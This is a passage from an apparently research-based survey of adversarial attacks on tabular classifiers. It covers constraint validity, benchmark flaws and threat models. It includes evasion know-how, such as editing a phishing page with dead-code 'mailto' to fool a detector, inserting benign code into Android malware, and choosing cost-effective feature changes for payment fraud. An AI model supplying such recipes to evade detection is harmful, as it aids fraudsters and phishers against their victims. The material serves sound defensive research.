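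Such rules capture the direction of a relation more easily than its exact form. A 10,800-dollar loan with an instalment of 340 dollars would pass the same comparison, although the correct instalment is 358.71 dollars. Comparing it with a second reference loan, of 10,500 dollars with an instalment of 348.75 dollars, would reveal the error. More rules and more reference records therefore catch more impossible loans.

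CaFA mines denial constraints automatically and tolerates violations of up to 1 per cent, so that a few faulty records don't eliminate a useful rule. To measure completeness, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated the share of unseen test records that obeyed all the learned rules. To measure soundness, they altered test records to break one of four hand-written rules and counted how many the learned rules rejected. The results for Bank Marketing were as follows.

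| Rule set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's rules | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% |

Valiant's rules accepted nearly every genuine client but missed 92 per cent of the deliberate violations. Many of the "valid" examples behind the 87.8 per cent success rate on Bank Marketing may therefore be impossible. The largest set of denial constraints caught every violation but also rejected 86 per cent of genuine clients. The researchers chose the set that best balanced accepting genuine clients and catching violations, as measured by the harmonic mean of the two rates.

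Even the 75.1 per cent depends on doubtful rules. Two of the four hand-written rules follow from the meaning of the data. For example, a client the bank has never contacted cannot have a known outcome from an earlier campaign. The other two require students to be single and no older than 35, and administrative staff to have a secondary education. But a student can be married and 40, and a few records in the dataset break the student rule. A learned set of rules can therefore score higher for soundness by excluding real people.

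Completeness also determines whether a vigilant system is practical. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training data alone, 1.7 per cent of the NSL-KDD test records and 0.45 per cent of the phishing test records violated these rules. A bank that enforced the chosen denial constraints would reject nearly 12 per cent of its genuine clients' records.

### One attack, different rules

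Replacing Valiant's rules with denial constraints greatly changed how vulnerable the same networks appeared. The table shows TabPGD's valid success rate after repairs, without CWL0.

| Dataset | Valiant's rules | Denial constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Bank Marketing | 88.5% | 28.4% |
| Adult | 82.7% | 32.5% |

The rules may not account for the whole drop. Denial constraints work on the original values, so the solver could keep its repairs within a precise budget, which is harder with Valiant's bins. A second experiment on Bank Marketing avoids this problem by varying only the number of denial constraints. As the harmonic mean of soundness and completeness rose from 13 to 80 per cent, CaFA's valid success rate fell from about 78 to about 30 per cent.

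The 78 per cent figure probably overstates the network's vulnerability because it includes many impossible clients, while the 30 per cent figure understates it by excluding some possible ones. The 30 per cent figure may also be too low because the solver missed valid records. Under the chosen constraints, only 56.7 per cent of the altered Bank Marketing records were valid after the repairs, although about 88 per cent of unaltered records obey the same rules. For many clients, the solver failed to find a valid record even though the original was valid.

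The choice of attack still mattered under the stricter rules. On the phishing data, TabPGD had a success rate of 67.0 per cent, compared with 43.5 per cent for MoEvA2 and 3.4 per cent for C-PGD. Filtering out invalid records would have been misleading here too. Without the solver, TabPGD fooled the network on 99.8 per cent of records, but only 19.3 per cent were both misclassified and valid.

The constraints mined for the phishing data also omitted subtle relations between different proportions of hyperlinks, a gap that Ben-Tov and colleagues noticed only when they tried to build real pages.

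### Records that are possible but unusual

Some relations between features follow no exact rule. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, give the example of an employee's performance rating, which depends on completed projects, feedback, overtime and perhaps other things the attacker doesn't know. They argue that an altered record should be coherent, meaning that its features fit together as they do in genuine records. An attack's success rate and the distance between the original and altered records don't measure coherence.

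Their method trains a regression model for each dependent feature to predict it from the rest of the record. Whenever the attack changes other features, the prediction replaces the old value. In a version of the intensive-care data, they use this method for four features whose dependencies have no known formula, including the highest and lowest blood pressure on the first day. This keeps a patient's values plausible, but a regression model predicts typical values and cannot guarantee that an exact rule holds. For example, an error of a few dollars in a loan's instalment would still make the loan impossible.

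Itzhakev and colleagues then test whether a detector could spot the altered records. They train one anomaly detector per class on genuine records, then check each altered record against the detector for the class the model assigned to it. A disguised botnet record might look ordinary among botnet traffic, or in the data as a whole, but strange among legitimate connections. They also use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, to look for contributions outside the range seen in genuine records of that class.

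These tests are more flexible than hard rules but can be less complete. One detector compresses and reconstructs each record, and flags it if the reconstruction error is more than half a standard deviation above the average. If the errors followed a bell curve, it would flag about 31 per cent of genuine records. An unusual record is not necessarily impossible, so a study that counted every flagged example as a failed attack would dismiss rare but genuine records and understate the model's vulnerability.

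### Adding rules as a defence

If rules restrict attackers, a defender might add some on purpose. Simonetto and colleagues tried this in their 2021 framework paper. They took pairs of important mutable features and added a yes-or-no column for each pair:

$$f_e(x) = (\hat{f}_1 \leq x_1) \oplus (\hat{f}_2 \leq x_2)$$

Here $\hat{f}_1$ and $\hat{f}_2$ are the features' averages in the training data, and $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two". The column is 1 if one feature is at or above its average and the other is below. The new rule requires the column to match this definition. The researchers chose this function because it has no useful gradient for an attack to follow.

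They retrained the models with the added columns and attacked them again with MoEvA2. The table shows the valid success rates.

| Model | Dataset | Original model | With added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LCLD | 97.48% | 80.43% |
| Neural network | CTU-13 | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | LCLD | 41.51% | 19.73% |
| Random forest | CTU-13 | 5.41% | 6.63% |
| Random forest | Malware | 39.30% | 28.52% |
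| Random forest | URL | 31.89% | 20.99% |

The increase for the CTU-13 forest doesn't contradict the argument about shrinking sets, because that argument applies only to a fixed model and the researchers had trained a new one. The zero for the CTU-13 network may also depend on how long the attack ran, because MoEvA2 had already needed hundreds of generations against the original network and the added rules may have slowed it further. On LCLD, the paper reports that MoEvA2 needed about 100 generations against defended networks to match the success rate it reached in 12 against the undefended one.

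The test assumes an attacker who knows the model, the added columns and the rules, which is a demanding standard for a defence. But it also assumes that the attacker edits the model's inputs directly and must keep the added columns consistent. In a deployed system, the defender's software would normally calculate these columns from the submitted data, so they would stay consistent whatever the attacker changed.

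Suppose the average loan is 9,000 dollars and the average income is 70,000. A borrower with an income of 60,000 applies for 10,000 dollars. The added column is 1, because only the loan is above average. If the borrower asks for 8,495 dollars instead, the column becomes 0. The borrower only has to enter the smaller amount, and the bank's software updates the column, whereas MoEvA2 has to find the change to the column as well. An attack that recalculates the column after each change, as CAPGD does for the instalment, would have the same advantage as the borrower.

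The perturbation budget may add another obstacle that exists only in the experiment. If the researchers included the added columns in the distance, flipping one would exceed the LCLD budget, just as flipping a yes-or-no feature did in the malware data, and this would rule out the switch to 8,495 dollars. A real borrower faces no such limit on a column the bank calculates, so part of the measured improvement could disappear against someone who changes the application itself. The retrained models may also be harder to fool for other reasons, however.

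## Which published robustness numbers and defence results are affected?

The most affected published figures are success rates for attacks whose examples nobody checked against the relations between features, and robustness scores from unconstrained attacks where invalid examples count as failed attacks. Some defence results are also misleading because researchers measured them on a single class, where a model can look robust by giving nearly every record the same label.

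### How many studies handle domain rules

In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues recorded which kinds of domain constraint each of the 53 studies took into account.

| Constraint | Studies | Share of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable features | 33 | 62% |
| Types and ranges | 38 | 72% |
| Relations between features | 28 | 53% |
| All of the above | 13 | 25% |

Three-quarters of the studies left out at least one kind of constraint. Some of the 40 sets of results may still be correct, because some datasets have no immutable features or no known relations between features. The reviewers could not tell whether researchers left constraints out because the data were simple or because the constraints were hard to enforce.

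The figure of 28 for relations is generous, because only 19 studies enforced them explicitly, for example with a projection, a solver or a penalty. Thirteen, including some of those 19, used implicit methods, mostly generative models, which learn to produce rows that resemble real ones but may not follow the rules. So 34 of the 53 studies did not enforce relations explicitly.

A study can also handle some rules and still publish a raw success rate. The reviewers define the success rate as the share of generated examples that are misclassified, and record validity separately. A study whose attack rounds whole-number features counts towards the 38 in the table, even if its altered loans have the wrong instalments.

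The review covers only studies that proposed a new attack, leaving out work that tested models with existing attacks or concentrated on defences. Researchers doing that kind of work can take PGD from a standard software library and run it unchanged on tabular data, so invalid examples may be more common there than in the studies reviewed.

### Where the 99 per cent comes from

Dyrmishi and colleagues also mention that up to 99 per cent of generated samples violate feasibility constraints, but this figure doesn't measure attacks. They credit it to Stoian and colleagues, almost certainly to *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024), which is about models that generate synthetic tables that resemble their training data, rather than examples meant to fool a classifier.

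The figure is also a maximum, so it is a poor guide to a typical generator or dataset. It does support separately checking records against the rules when an attack relies on a generative model to keep them realistic. It doesn't measure how often PGD breaks those rules.

The figure is more relevant to defences, because TabularBench produces extra training data with the same five generators that Stoian and colleagues used. Some of its models may therefore have learned from rows that could not exist.

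### TabularBench with and without constraints

For TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues trained each of the five networks from their attack paper on LCLD, URL, CTU-13, WiDS and the malware collection, with and without adversarial training. They also tried six ways of adding synthetic rows. Five use the generators. The sixth, Cutmix, takes two rows of the same class and mixes half of their features at random, so it could combine one borrower's loan amount with another's instalment.

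The leaderboard gives each model's accuracy on the critical class (such as phishing addresses or defaulting loans) without an attack, under an unconstrained attack, and under CAA, a constraint-aware attack. The table shows these scores on the URL dataset for networks without adversarial training or synthetic data.

| Network | No attack | Unconstrained attack | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
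| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |

A company that chose its phishing detector by the unconstrained scores would pick RLN, even though valid attacks removed nearly all of RLN's accuracy. STG, the best network under CAA, would rank third by the unconstrained scores, far behind the top two.

On LCLD, the unconstrained attack appears to have no effect. RLN scores 68.3 per cent both without an attack and under the unconstrained attack, but 0.0 per cent under CAA. For all 70 LCLD models, the score under the unconstrained attack is within 0.1 percentage points of the score without an attack.

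An attacker who can ignore the instalment formula has more options than one who must obey it, so these scores cannot mean that the network resists unconstrained changes. The benchmark probably counts invalid examples as failed attacks. If so, the "unconstrained" column measures robustness only to the examples that pass the validity filter, much as protocol B in FraudBench does.

An unconstrained attack can make a model look too vulnerable if invalid examples count as successes, or too safe if they count as failures. This explains why Simonetto and colleagues warn that ignoring constraints overestimates robustness, while other critics warn that it underestimates it.

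Without adversarial training, the correlation between unconstrained and constrained scores is 0.62 for WiDS and 0.15 for LCLD, according to the researchers' appendix. The WiDS correlation is too high to support their conclusion that the scores are unrelated. The LCLD correlation is exactly the same as that between constrained robustness and accuracy without an attack, as one would expect if the unconstrained attack had no measured effect.

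On the URL dataset, adversarial training nearly removes the gap between constrained and unconstrained scores. The two differ by at most 2.9 points for networks trained this way without synthetic data. Unconstrained scores can therefore be a fair guide for some models and badly wrong for others on the same data.

### Models that flag almost everything

The leaderboard's robustness scores cover only the critical class, so they don't penalise false alarms. A detector that labels all traffic as botnet would have a robust accuracy of 100 per cent, since it would still label any altered botnet record as botnet.

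Some models come close to this. In a screenshot of the CTU-13 leaderboard from June 2024, the highest-ranked STG model has a robust accuracy of 98.3 per cent but a precision of 1.3 per cent, so only about one in 80 records it flags is botnet traffic. Most security teams would prefer the STG model with neither adversarial training nor synthetic data, which has a slightly lower robust accuracy, 95.3 per cent, and a precision of 98.2 per cent.

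The leaderboard shows precision and other measures alongside robustness, so a careful reader can spot the problem. The paper's main charts also leave out models whose performance collapsed. Researchers can submit new models, so the ranking may have changed since the 2024 screenshot.

Simonetto and colleagues described all their malware networks as completely robust, even without a defence, and left the malware data out of their study of synthetic training data. But their $L_2$ budget of 0.5, like the smaller one in the 2021 tests, may have ruled out any change to a yes-or-no feature, such as making a program import one more function. The networks may be robust to tiny changes in quantities such as byte frequencies and still be easy to fool by editing a program.

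### Why training on invalid examples might work

Adversarial training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the worst altered version of each training record:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\, l(h_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes within the budget. If the training ignores domain constraints, $S$ includes changes that produce impossible records. But it also includes every valid change of the same size, so

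$$\max_{\delta \in S,\; x+\delta \models \Omega} l(h_\theta(x+\delta), y) \;\leq\; \max_{\delta \in S} l(h_\theta(x+\delta), y).$$

A model that classifies an input correctly under the worst unconstrained change within a given budget also classifies it correctly under every valid change within that budget. Training on invalid examples can therefore, in principle, protect against valid attacks.

The argument can fail in practice. PGD may not find the worst change, and the model may learn to resist only the changes it was trained on. A real attacker may also make larger changes than the training allowed. And a model that uses capacity on impossible loans may classify real ones less well.

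### Botnets, text and malware

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training models on examples from unrealistic attacks protects them against realistic ones. They measured these models' accuracy against realistic attacks and compared it with that of models trained on the same number of realistic examples. They also increased the number of unrealistic examples to see whether having more could make up for their lack of realism.

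The motive was cost. The table shows the average time each attack took to produce one example.

| Domain | Unrealistic attack | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | PGD: 0.12 s | FENCE: 0.95 s |
| Text | DeepWordBug: 0.15 s | TextFooler: 0.7 s; PWWS: 0.57 s |
| Malware | PGD: 0.002 s | AIMED: 45.3 s |

At these speeds, PGD would need 20 seconds to make 10,000 malware examples, while AIMED would need more than five days. Realistic attacks also take more work to set up. Researchers have to write down the domain rules or, for malware, run the attack in an isolated virtual machine to protect their own systems.

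On botnet traffic, the FENCE attack by Chernikova and Oprea changes an influential feature and then updates the features that depend on it, so that the traffic record stays consistent. Training on PGD examples, which take little compute to generate, protected the detector effectively against FENCE, although PGD does not account for these dependencies.

On text, training on unrealistic examples helped only partly. The realistic attack TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, so its sentences still read normally.

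On malware, PGD's examples gave no useful protection against AIMED, which edits program files directly, and generating more of them did not help. The study classed only AIMED as realistic on malware, though it also timed MoEvA2 there, at 36 seconds per example. A set of feature values can satisfy every written rule without corresponding to a program that runs.

### What separated the useful examples from the useless ones

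To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction and size of the changes that each attack made. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two attacks change a record in the same direction, 0 if the directions are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For size they defined aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

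An attack's aggressiveness is the distance from the original record $x$ to the altered record $\hat{x}$, divided by the distance from $x$ to the nearest real record that the model correctly places in the attacker's target class. For example, an attack that moves a malicious program by half its distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless program has an aggressiveness of 0.5.

In the botnet and text experiments, the useful unrealistic examples went in similar directions to the realistic ones and were about as aggressive. In the malware experiment, the unrealistic examples went in different directions and were much less aggressive. The malware result fits the gap in the argument about budgets, because training against small changes does not guarantee robustness to large ones. But direction and aggressiveness both differed on malware, and three domains are too few to tell which matters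 more.

In the loan example, PGD's change and the valid change are almost perpendicular. PGD uses its whole budget to raise the scaled amount by 0.05 and lower the scaled instalment by 0.05. The valid loan of 8,495 dollars lowers the amount by 0.038 and the instalment by 0.05. The cosine similarity of the two changes is about 0.14. Judging by direction alone, a network trained on PGD's loan would learn little about the valid one.

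### Networks trained on PGD examples

Yet training on PGD examples protected some credit models. In the paper that introduced CAA, Simonetto and colleagues retrained their networks this way and attacked them again. PGD doesn't enforce the instalment formula, so almost all the altered loans in the training data were probably invalid. The table shows accuracy on the critical class under CAA, first with ordinary and then with adversarial training.

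| Network | LCLD | URL | CTU-13 | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9 → 70.3% | 8.9 → 56.7% | 95.3 → 95.3% | 45.9 → 65.1% |
| RLN | 0.0 → 63.0% | 10.8 → 56.2% | 94.0 → 97.1% | 60.9 → 66.6% |
| VIME | 2.4 → 10.4% | 49.5 → 69.8% | 40.8 → 94.0% | 50.3 → 52.1% |
| STG | 53.6 → 12.1% | 58.0 → 90.0% | 95.3 → 95.1% | 63.8 → 45.2% |
| TabNet | 0.4 → 0.0% | 11.0 → 91.8% | 0.0 → 0.2% | 5.3 → 58.4% |

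RLN improved from 0.0 to 63.0 per cent on LCLD with little loss in performance on unattacked loans. Its accuracy on defaulting loans without an attack rose slightly, from 68.3 to 69.5 per cent. The share of good loans it wrongly flagged, calculated from the precision and recall in TabularBench, rose only from about 37 to 39 per cent.

TabNet's results look much worse once the other class is included. On URL, its robust accuracy rose by 81 points, the largest gain in the table, but the retrained network wrongly flags about 59 per cent of legitimate addresses as phishing, up from less than 5 per cent. On WiDS, the gain of 53 points is worthless because the retrained network predicts death for nearly every patient and is right for only 10.4 per cent of them.

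The opposite happened on LCLD and CTU-13, where the retrained TabNet almost never predicts the critical class. Its accuracy without an attack fell from 67.4 to 0.0 per cent on defaulting loans and from 96.1 to 0.2 per cent on botnet records. It still classifies 79.9 per cent of all LCLD loans correctly because about 80 per cent of borrowers repay. STG's accuracy on defaulting loans also fell, from 66.4 to 15.6 per cent, so most of its apparent loss of robustness happened before any attack.

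TabNet still ranks the CTU-13 records well. TabularBench also reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen botnet record a higher risk score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. For TabNet, it fell only from 0.996 to 0.978, but nearly all the network's scores are below the threshold for raising an alarm. A lower threshold could restore much of its accuracy, though it would also change the robust accuracy, and the published figures don't show by how much.

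The CTU-13 results for VIME and RLN may also be unreliable, because they come from CAA's default search, which was too short to break the original RLN network. The short search might explain VIME's rise to 94.0 per cent after retraining. False alarms don't explain it, because VIME kept its precision and recall.

TabularBench shows that synthetic data can add to the protection from adversarial training. On LCLD, VIME's robust accuracy was 1.8 per cent with synthetic rows from the generator CTGAN alone, 10.4 per cent with adversarial training alone and 76.8 per cent with both. The share of good loans it wrongly flagged also rose, from about 36 per cent for the original network to 53 per cent. A lender would have to weigh the additional rejected customers against the fraud or losses the defence prevents.

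The attacker's budget also affects the robustness of defended models. On the URL dataset, raising the budget from 0.5 to 5 reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained TabNet to zero. When synthetic data was added to the training, robust accuracy stayed above 40 per cent at the higher budget.

### Rereading a published number

A reader can check a published success rate or robust accuracy with six questions:

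1. Did the researchers check whether the altered records were valid? If not, the figure is a raw success rate.
2. Which rules did they check? Types and ranges alone would pass a loan with the wrong instalment. As Ben-Tov and colleagues' tests showed, a different set of rules can greatly change the same attack's success rate.
3. What is the denominator? Invalid examples may count as successes, count as failures or drop out altogether.
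4. How strong was the attack? A high robust accuracy means little if the attack was weak, stopped early or relied only on gradients.
5. Which class did they attack, and how does the model treat the other one? A robust accuracy for phishing addresses needs a false-alarm rate beside it.
6. What was the budget, and on what scale? The answer shows whether the attacker could change a category or a yes-or-no feature at all.

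If a paper gives only a raw success rate, readers can do very little to correct it. If an attack flipped 80 per cent of the predictions, its valid success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent. The share of records that a better attack could fool with valid changes could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. On the LCLD network, for example, PGD failed on most of the loans that MoEvA2 could get misclassified with valid changes.

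### LowProFool as a test case

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, the 2019 paper that introduced LowProFool, is worth rereading. It had 115 citations, the most of any general-purpose paper in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review. The paper counts an attack as successful when the prediction flips.

Some of the six questions have clear answers for LowProFool. Simonetto and colleagues list it as an attack for continuous features that enforces no rules about categories, whole numbers or relations between features, so its success rate is a raw one that may count invalid examples. The attack also penalises changes to important features instead of capping the total distance, so its results aren't comparable with those of attacks with a fixed $L_2$ budget.

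In later tests by Simonetto and colleagues, LowProFool found valid adversarial examples (those that satisfy the constraints) for only three records across all models and datasets, compared with 132 for C-PGD.

But the new tests don't measure how many of the original paper's successes were valid. They used different models, and LowProFool had to be extended to handle features that weren't continuous. Readers also can't tell from the scores whether LowProFool failed to flip a prediction, broke a rule or exceeded the budget, because the record counts as correctly classified in all three cases.

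Anyone with the original altered records could run a rule checker on them and calculate the 2019 attack's valid success rate. Anyone who also had the original models could run CAA and find out how many records a stronger attacker could disguise. The published success rate alone is not enough to work out either number.

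## What else must a realistic threat model specify?

A valid row breaks none of the written rules, but an attacker may still be unable or unwilling to carry out the attack it represents. A realistic threat model must also state which rules the deployed system enforces, whether the attacker can create the real object that the row describes, what the attacker would spend and gain, and what the attacker knows.

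The borrower can easily produce the valid loan of 8,495 dollars by typing a smaller number into the application form. But the borrower wanted 10,000 dollars and gets 1,505 less, which may defeat the purpose. The borrower also has to discover that 8,495 dollars works, and the gradients used to find this amount come from inside the lender's model.

### Which rules can an attacker break?

Researchers usually list all domain constraints together, although the constraints hold for different reasons. Some hold because the system computes the feature itself. If a lender's software calculates the instalment from the amount, rate and term, no applicant can submit the loan that PGD generated, of 10,800 dollars with an instalment of 312.14 dollars. Similarly, a phishing detector counts the characters in an address, so no phisher can make it record an address as shorter than the hostname it contains.

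Other rules hold only if an input check enforces them. A loan application form might offer terms of 36 and 60 months while the server accepts any number. An applicant who bypasses the form could then ask for 47 months, and the model would score a loan unlike any in its training data. The attack fails if the server checks the term.

A rule can also describe a regularity that need not hold, and this may not be clear from the data alone. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how often the records in Bank Marketing obey the rules they had written by hand. The rule about clients the bank has never contacted is true by definition and holds for 100.0 per cent of records. The rule that administrative staff have a secondary education also holds for 100.0 per cent, although a university graduate could work in an office. An attacker can break a regularity like this, but an analyst or an anomaly detector may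 notice the odd record.

| Why the rule holds | Example | What happens to a row that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The system computes the feature | The instalment formula | It can never reach the model |
| An input check enforces it | A term of 36 or 60 months | It reaches the model if nobody checks |
| The data happen to follow it | Administrative staff have a secondary education | It reaches the model but may look odd |

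A rule's row in this table can depend on the system. For example, the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts needs a check if the applicant types in the numbers, but if a credit bureau supplies them, the applicant can't change either. The income limit taken from the highest value in the LCLD training data is only a regularity, yet Simonetto and colleagues enforce it as strictly as the instalment formula.

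### From a row to a real object

Most attackers can't edit the model's input directly. They have to change a web page, a program or an application, which the system then turns into a row. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of rows the feature space. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into a row $x = \varphi(z)$.

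Software can extract a row from a page, but it usually can't work backwards. Many pages produce the same row, and some rows match no page at all. The gradient can therefore tell an attacker which row would fool the model without showing how to edit the page. The attacker needs a sequence of edits $T$ that turns $z$ into a new object $T(z)$, and Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for it:

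1. The attacker can make the edits. A phisher can rewrite a page's HTML but not the page rank that a search engine gives it.
2. The object still does its job. A phishing page has to go on collecting passwords.
3. The object looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
4. The edits survive preprocessing, such as a step that deletes unused code before the model sees the object.

Edits also have side effects. If $\delta^*$ is the change the attacker wants and $\eta$ is the extra change needed to meet the four conditions, the model receives

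$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta.$$

If an attack calls for a hostname five characters longer, the phisher has to register another domain, which also lengthens the whole address by the same amount and may leave the site without a page rank. These side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can help the attack or ruin it.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove a necessary condition and a sufficient one. A real object can fool the model only if some change to its row does so under the feature-space constraints $\Omega$. Such an object certainly exists if the attacker can also produce every permitted change exactly:

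$$\forall \delta \models \Omega,\;\; \exists T:\;\; T(z) \models \Gamma \;\text{ and }\; \varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta,$$

where $\Gamma$ stands for the four conditions. An attacker who can set each pixel of an image separately meets this requirement. Someone attacking a tabular classifier rarely does, but one change that fools the model and that the attacker can produce is enough.

If an exhaustive search finds no row that obeys the rules and fools the model, no real object can fool it either, provided the rules exclude nothing an attacker could build. This guarantee fails if a rule describes only a regularity. For example, a rule that administrative staff have a secondary education excludes graduates from the test, even though one might fool the model. A perturbation budget can also break the guarantee, because a real attacker may make larger changes than the budget allows. A row that does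 fool the model doesn't prove that anyone could build the corresponding object.

To show that real objects can meet all four conditions, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a malware detector that represents an Android app as a row of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. Their attack takes working pieces of code from harmless apps and inserts them into a malicious one. Because it only adds code, the malicious part keeps working. In experiments on a dataset of 170,000 apps, the attack evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version, and took a few minutes per app on average. An earlier attack had added entries only to the manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions. A filter could remove the unused permissions, so that attack might not survive preprocessing.

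### Eleven phishing pages

Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to turn their altered rows into websites. They started with 11 pages that their neural network had correctly flagged as phishing, all from the PhishTank archive. They wrote software to extract each page's features, ran CaFA on the resulting row, and edited the page's address and HTML by hand, using the altered row as a guide. They repeated this with other attacks and with parts of CaFA switched off.

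One of the pages asks visitors to log in to services such as Office 365 and sends their passwords to a malicious server. Its recipe lengthened the address from 112 to 113 characters, reduced its digit count from 15 to 14, and required the HTML to contain the "mailto" function, which the network uses as a sign that the page submits information by email. The researchers put "mailto" inside JavaScript that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, and the network no longer flagged it.

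At best, the method worked for 6 of the 11 pages, or about 55 per cent. With so few pages, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 79 per cent. Some of the other recipes described pages that the researchers could not build, and some altered rows did not fool the network in the first place.

Adding the mined denial constraints didn't make the recipes any easier to build than changing few features did. Altering only the links took less work than altering several connected parts of the page. Small changes to the address also helped, because a drastic change could force a phisher to buy a new domain.

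If preprocessing removed code that never runs, it would undo the "mailto" edit, one of the page's three changes, and the detector might then catch the page again.

### What an attack costs and earns

A fraudster might change a payment from 200 to 2,000 dollars, which is a large change by any norm, and still evade detection. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that an attacker of tabular data cares about money rather than distance. They therefore replace the perturbation budget with a limit on cost:

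$$F(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad c(x, x') \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $F$ is the classifier, $c(x,x')$ is the price of turning record $x$ into $x'$, and $\varepsilon$ is now an amount of money. They also consider an attacker who compares the cost with the gain $g(x')$ and wants a profit of at least $\tau$:

$$g(x') - c(x, x') \geq \tau.$$

For IEEE-CIS, the researchers estimate that changing the device type costs 10 cents, a new email domain 20 cents and a different type of payment card 20 dollars on darknet markets. The attacker gains the amount of the payment. Under one-hot encoding, switching the device and switching the card change the input by the same amount, although the card costs 200 times as much. An $L_2$ budget of 0.5 would rule out both changes.

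Suppose the model flags two fraudulent payments, one of 15 dollars and one of 2,000, and accepts each only if the fraudster changes all three features. The changes cost 20.30 dollars per payment, so the fraudster would gain 1,979.70 dollars on the larger payment and lose 5.30 on the smaller. A cost limit of 10 dollars would rule out both attacks, including the profitable one, while a limit of 30 dollars would allow both, including the one that loses money. An attacker who only wants to break even ($\tau = 0$) would make the changes only for the larger payment.

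Kireev and colleagues count any attack that achieves the attacker's goal as a threat, so they don't require the altered record to keep its true class. That works well for fraud, since a stolen card remains stolen whatever device the thief uses. It works less well for credit, because a borrower who really takes a smaller loan may be more likely to repay it. If so, the lender has lost nothing by approving the loan.

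Their attack changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that most raises the model's score for the wrong class per dollar. Suppose a new device costs $0.10 and raises the score by 0.02, while a new card costs $20 and raises it by 0.30. The attack tries the device first, because it gains 0.2 per dollar and the card only 0.015. The attack needs the model's scores but not its gradients.

The table gives success rates averaged over a logistic regression, a gradient-boosted tree model and TabNet. The TwitterBot dataset contains accounts run by people and by software.

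| Dataset | Lower cost limit | Higher cost limit | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 45.3% (10 dollars) | 56.6% (30 dollars) | 56.2% |
| TwitterBot | 80.2% (1,000 dollars) | 85.4% (10,000 dollars) | 21.6% |

On IEEE-CIS, a limit of 10 dollars rules out a new card, which leaves the attack only cheaper changes. It still flipped 45.3 per cent of the predictions, for at most 30 cents each, and nearly all the successful attacks gained more than they cost. On TwitterBot, most of the successful attacks cost more than the account was worth, so the 80.2 per cent success rate alone would overstate how many were worth making.

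These results depend heavily on the assumed prices and gains. For TwitterBot, the gain is the account's number of followers, which in effect values each follower at one dollar. For HomeCredit, a dataset of home-loan applications, the gain is the whole loan, as if the borrower repaid nothing. That assumption largely explains why the average profit on HomeCredit was 400,000 to 600,000 dollars when the researchers limited only the cost.

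The choice of limit also affects defences. Adversarial training with the same cost limit for every record did little to protect the HomeCredit models from profit-seeking attackers, and in one case raised the attackers' profit. These attackers spend more on larger loans, which a uniform limit doesn't account for. Training with limits based on each loan's value improved robustness both to profit-seeking attackers and to attackers with a uniform cost limit.

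The researchers compared these defences with a model that ignores every feature the attacker can change. Ignoring those features lowered accuracy on TwitterBot only from 77.5 to 77.3 per cent, so adversarial training could add almost nothing. The loss was larger on IEEE-CIS (from 75.5 to 68.5 per cent) and HomeCredit (from 68.0 to 55.6 per cent).

Kireev and colleagues avoid features that depend on one another, so their attack doesn't handle rules like the instalment formula. Most of their experiments also assume that changing the features doesn't change the attacker's gain, which is false for a borrower who settles for 8,495 dollars. A defender who applies the method has to guess the attacker's prices. A low estimate is safe, because a model that resists attackers who can buy a card for 10 dollars also resists those who have to pay 20.

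### What the attacker knows

In their 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues define ten threat models by what the attacker knows. There are five levels of access, A to E, each with two versions. The attacker knows the domain constraints in version 1 but not in version 2.

| Level | Access to the model | Access to data |
|---|---|---|
| A | Weights and gradients | The full training set |
| B | Answers to queries | The full training set |
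| C | None | The full training set |
| D | None | Part of the training set, such as 10% |
| E | None | A separate dataset from the same distribution |

At level B, the attacker runs MoEvA2, which sends many altered versions of a record to the model. The table shows RLN's robust accuracy without adversarial training as the number of queries per record increases.

| Dataset | 2,500 queries | 10,000 queries | 40,000 queries |
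|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 61.2% | 23.6% | 13.4% |
| LCLD | 1.7% | 0.6% | 7.6% |
| CTU-13 | 96.4% | 94.0% | 1.0% |

A limit on queries would help the phishing and botnet detectors, because an attacker who can send only 2,500 queries per record does far less damage than one who can send 40,000. The limit would have to be much stricter to help the credit model, which had lost nearly all its accuracy after 2,500 queries. But a lender would easily notice even 2,500 loan applications from one borrower.

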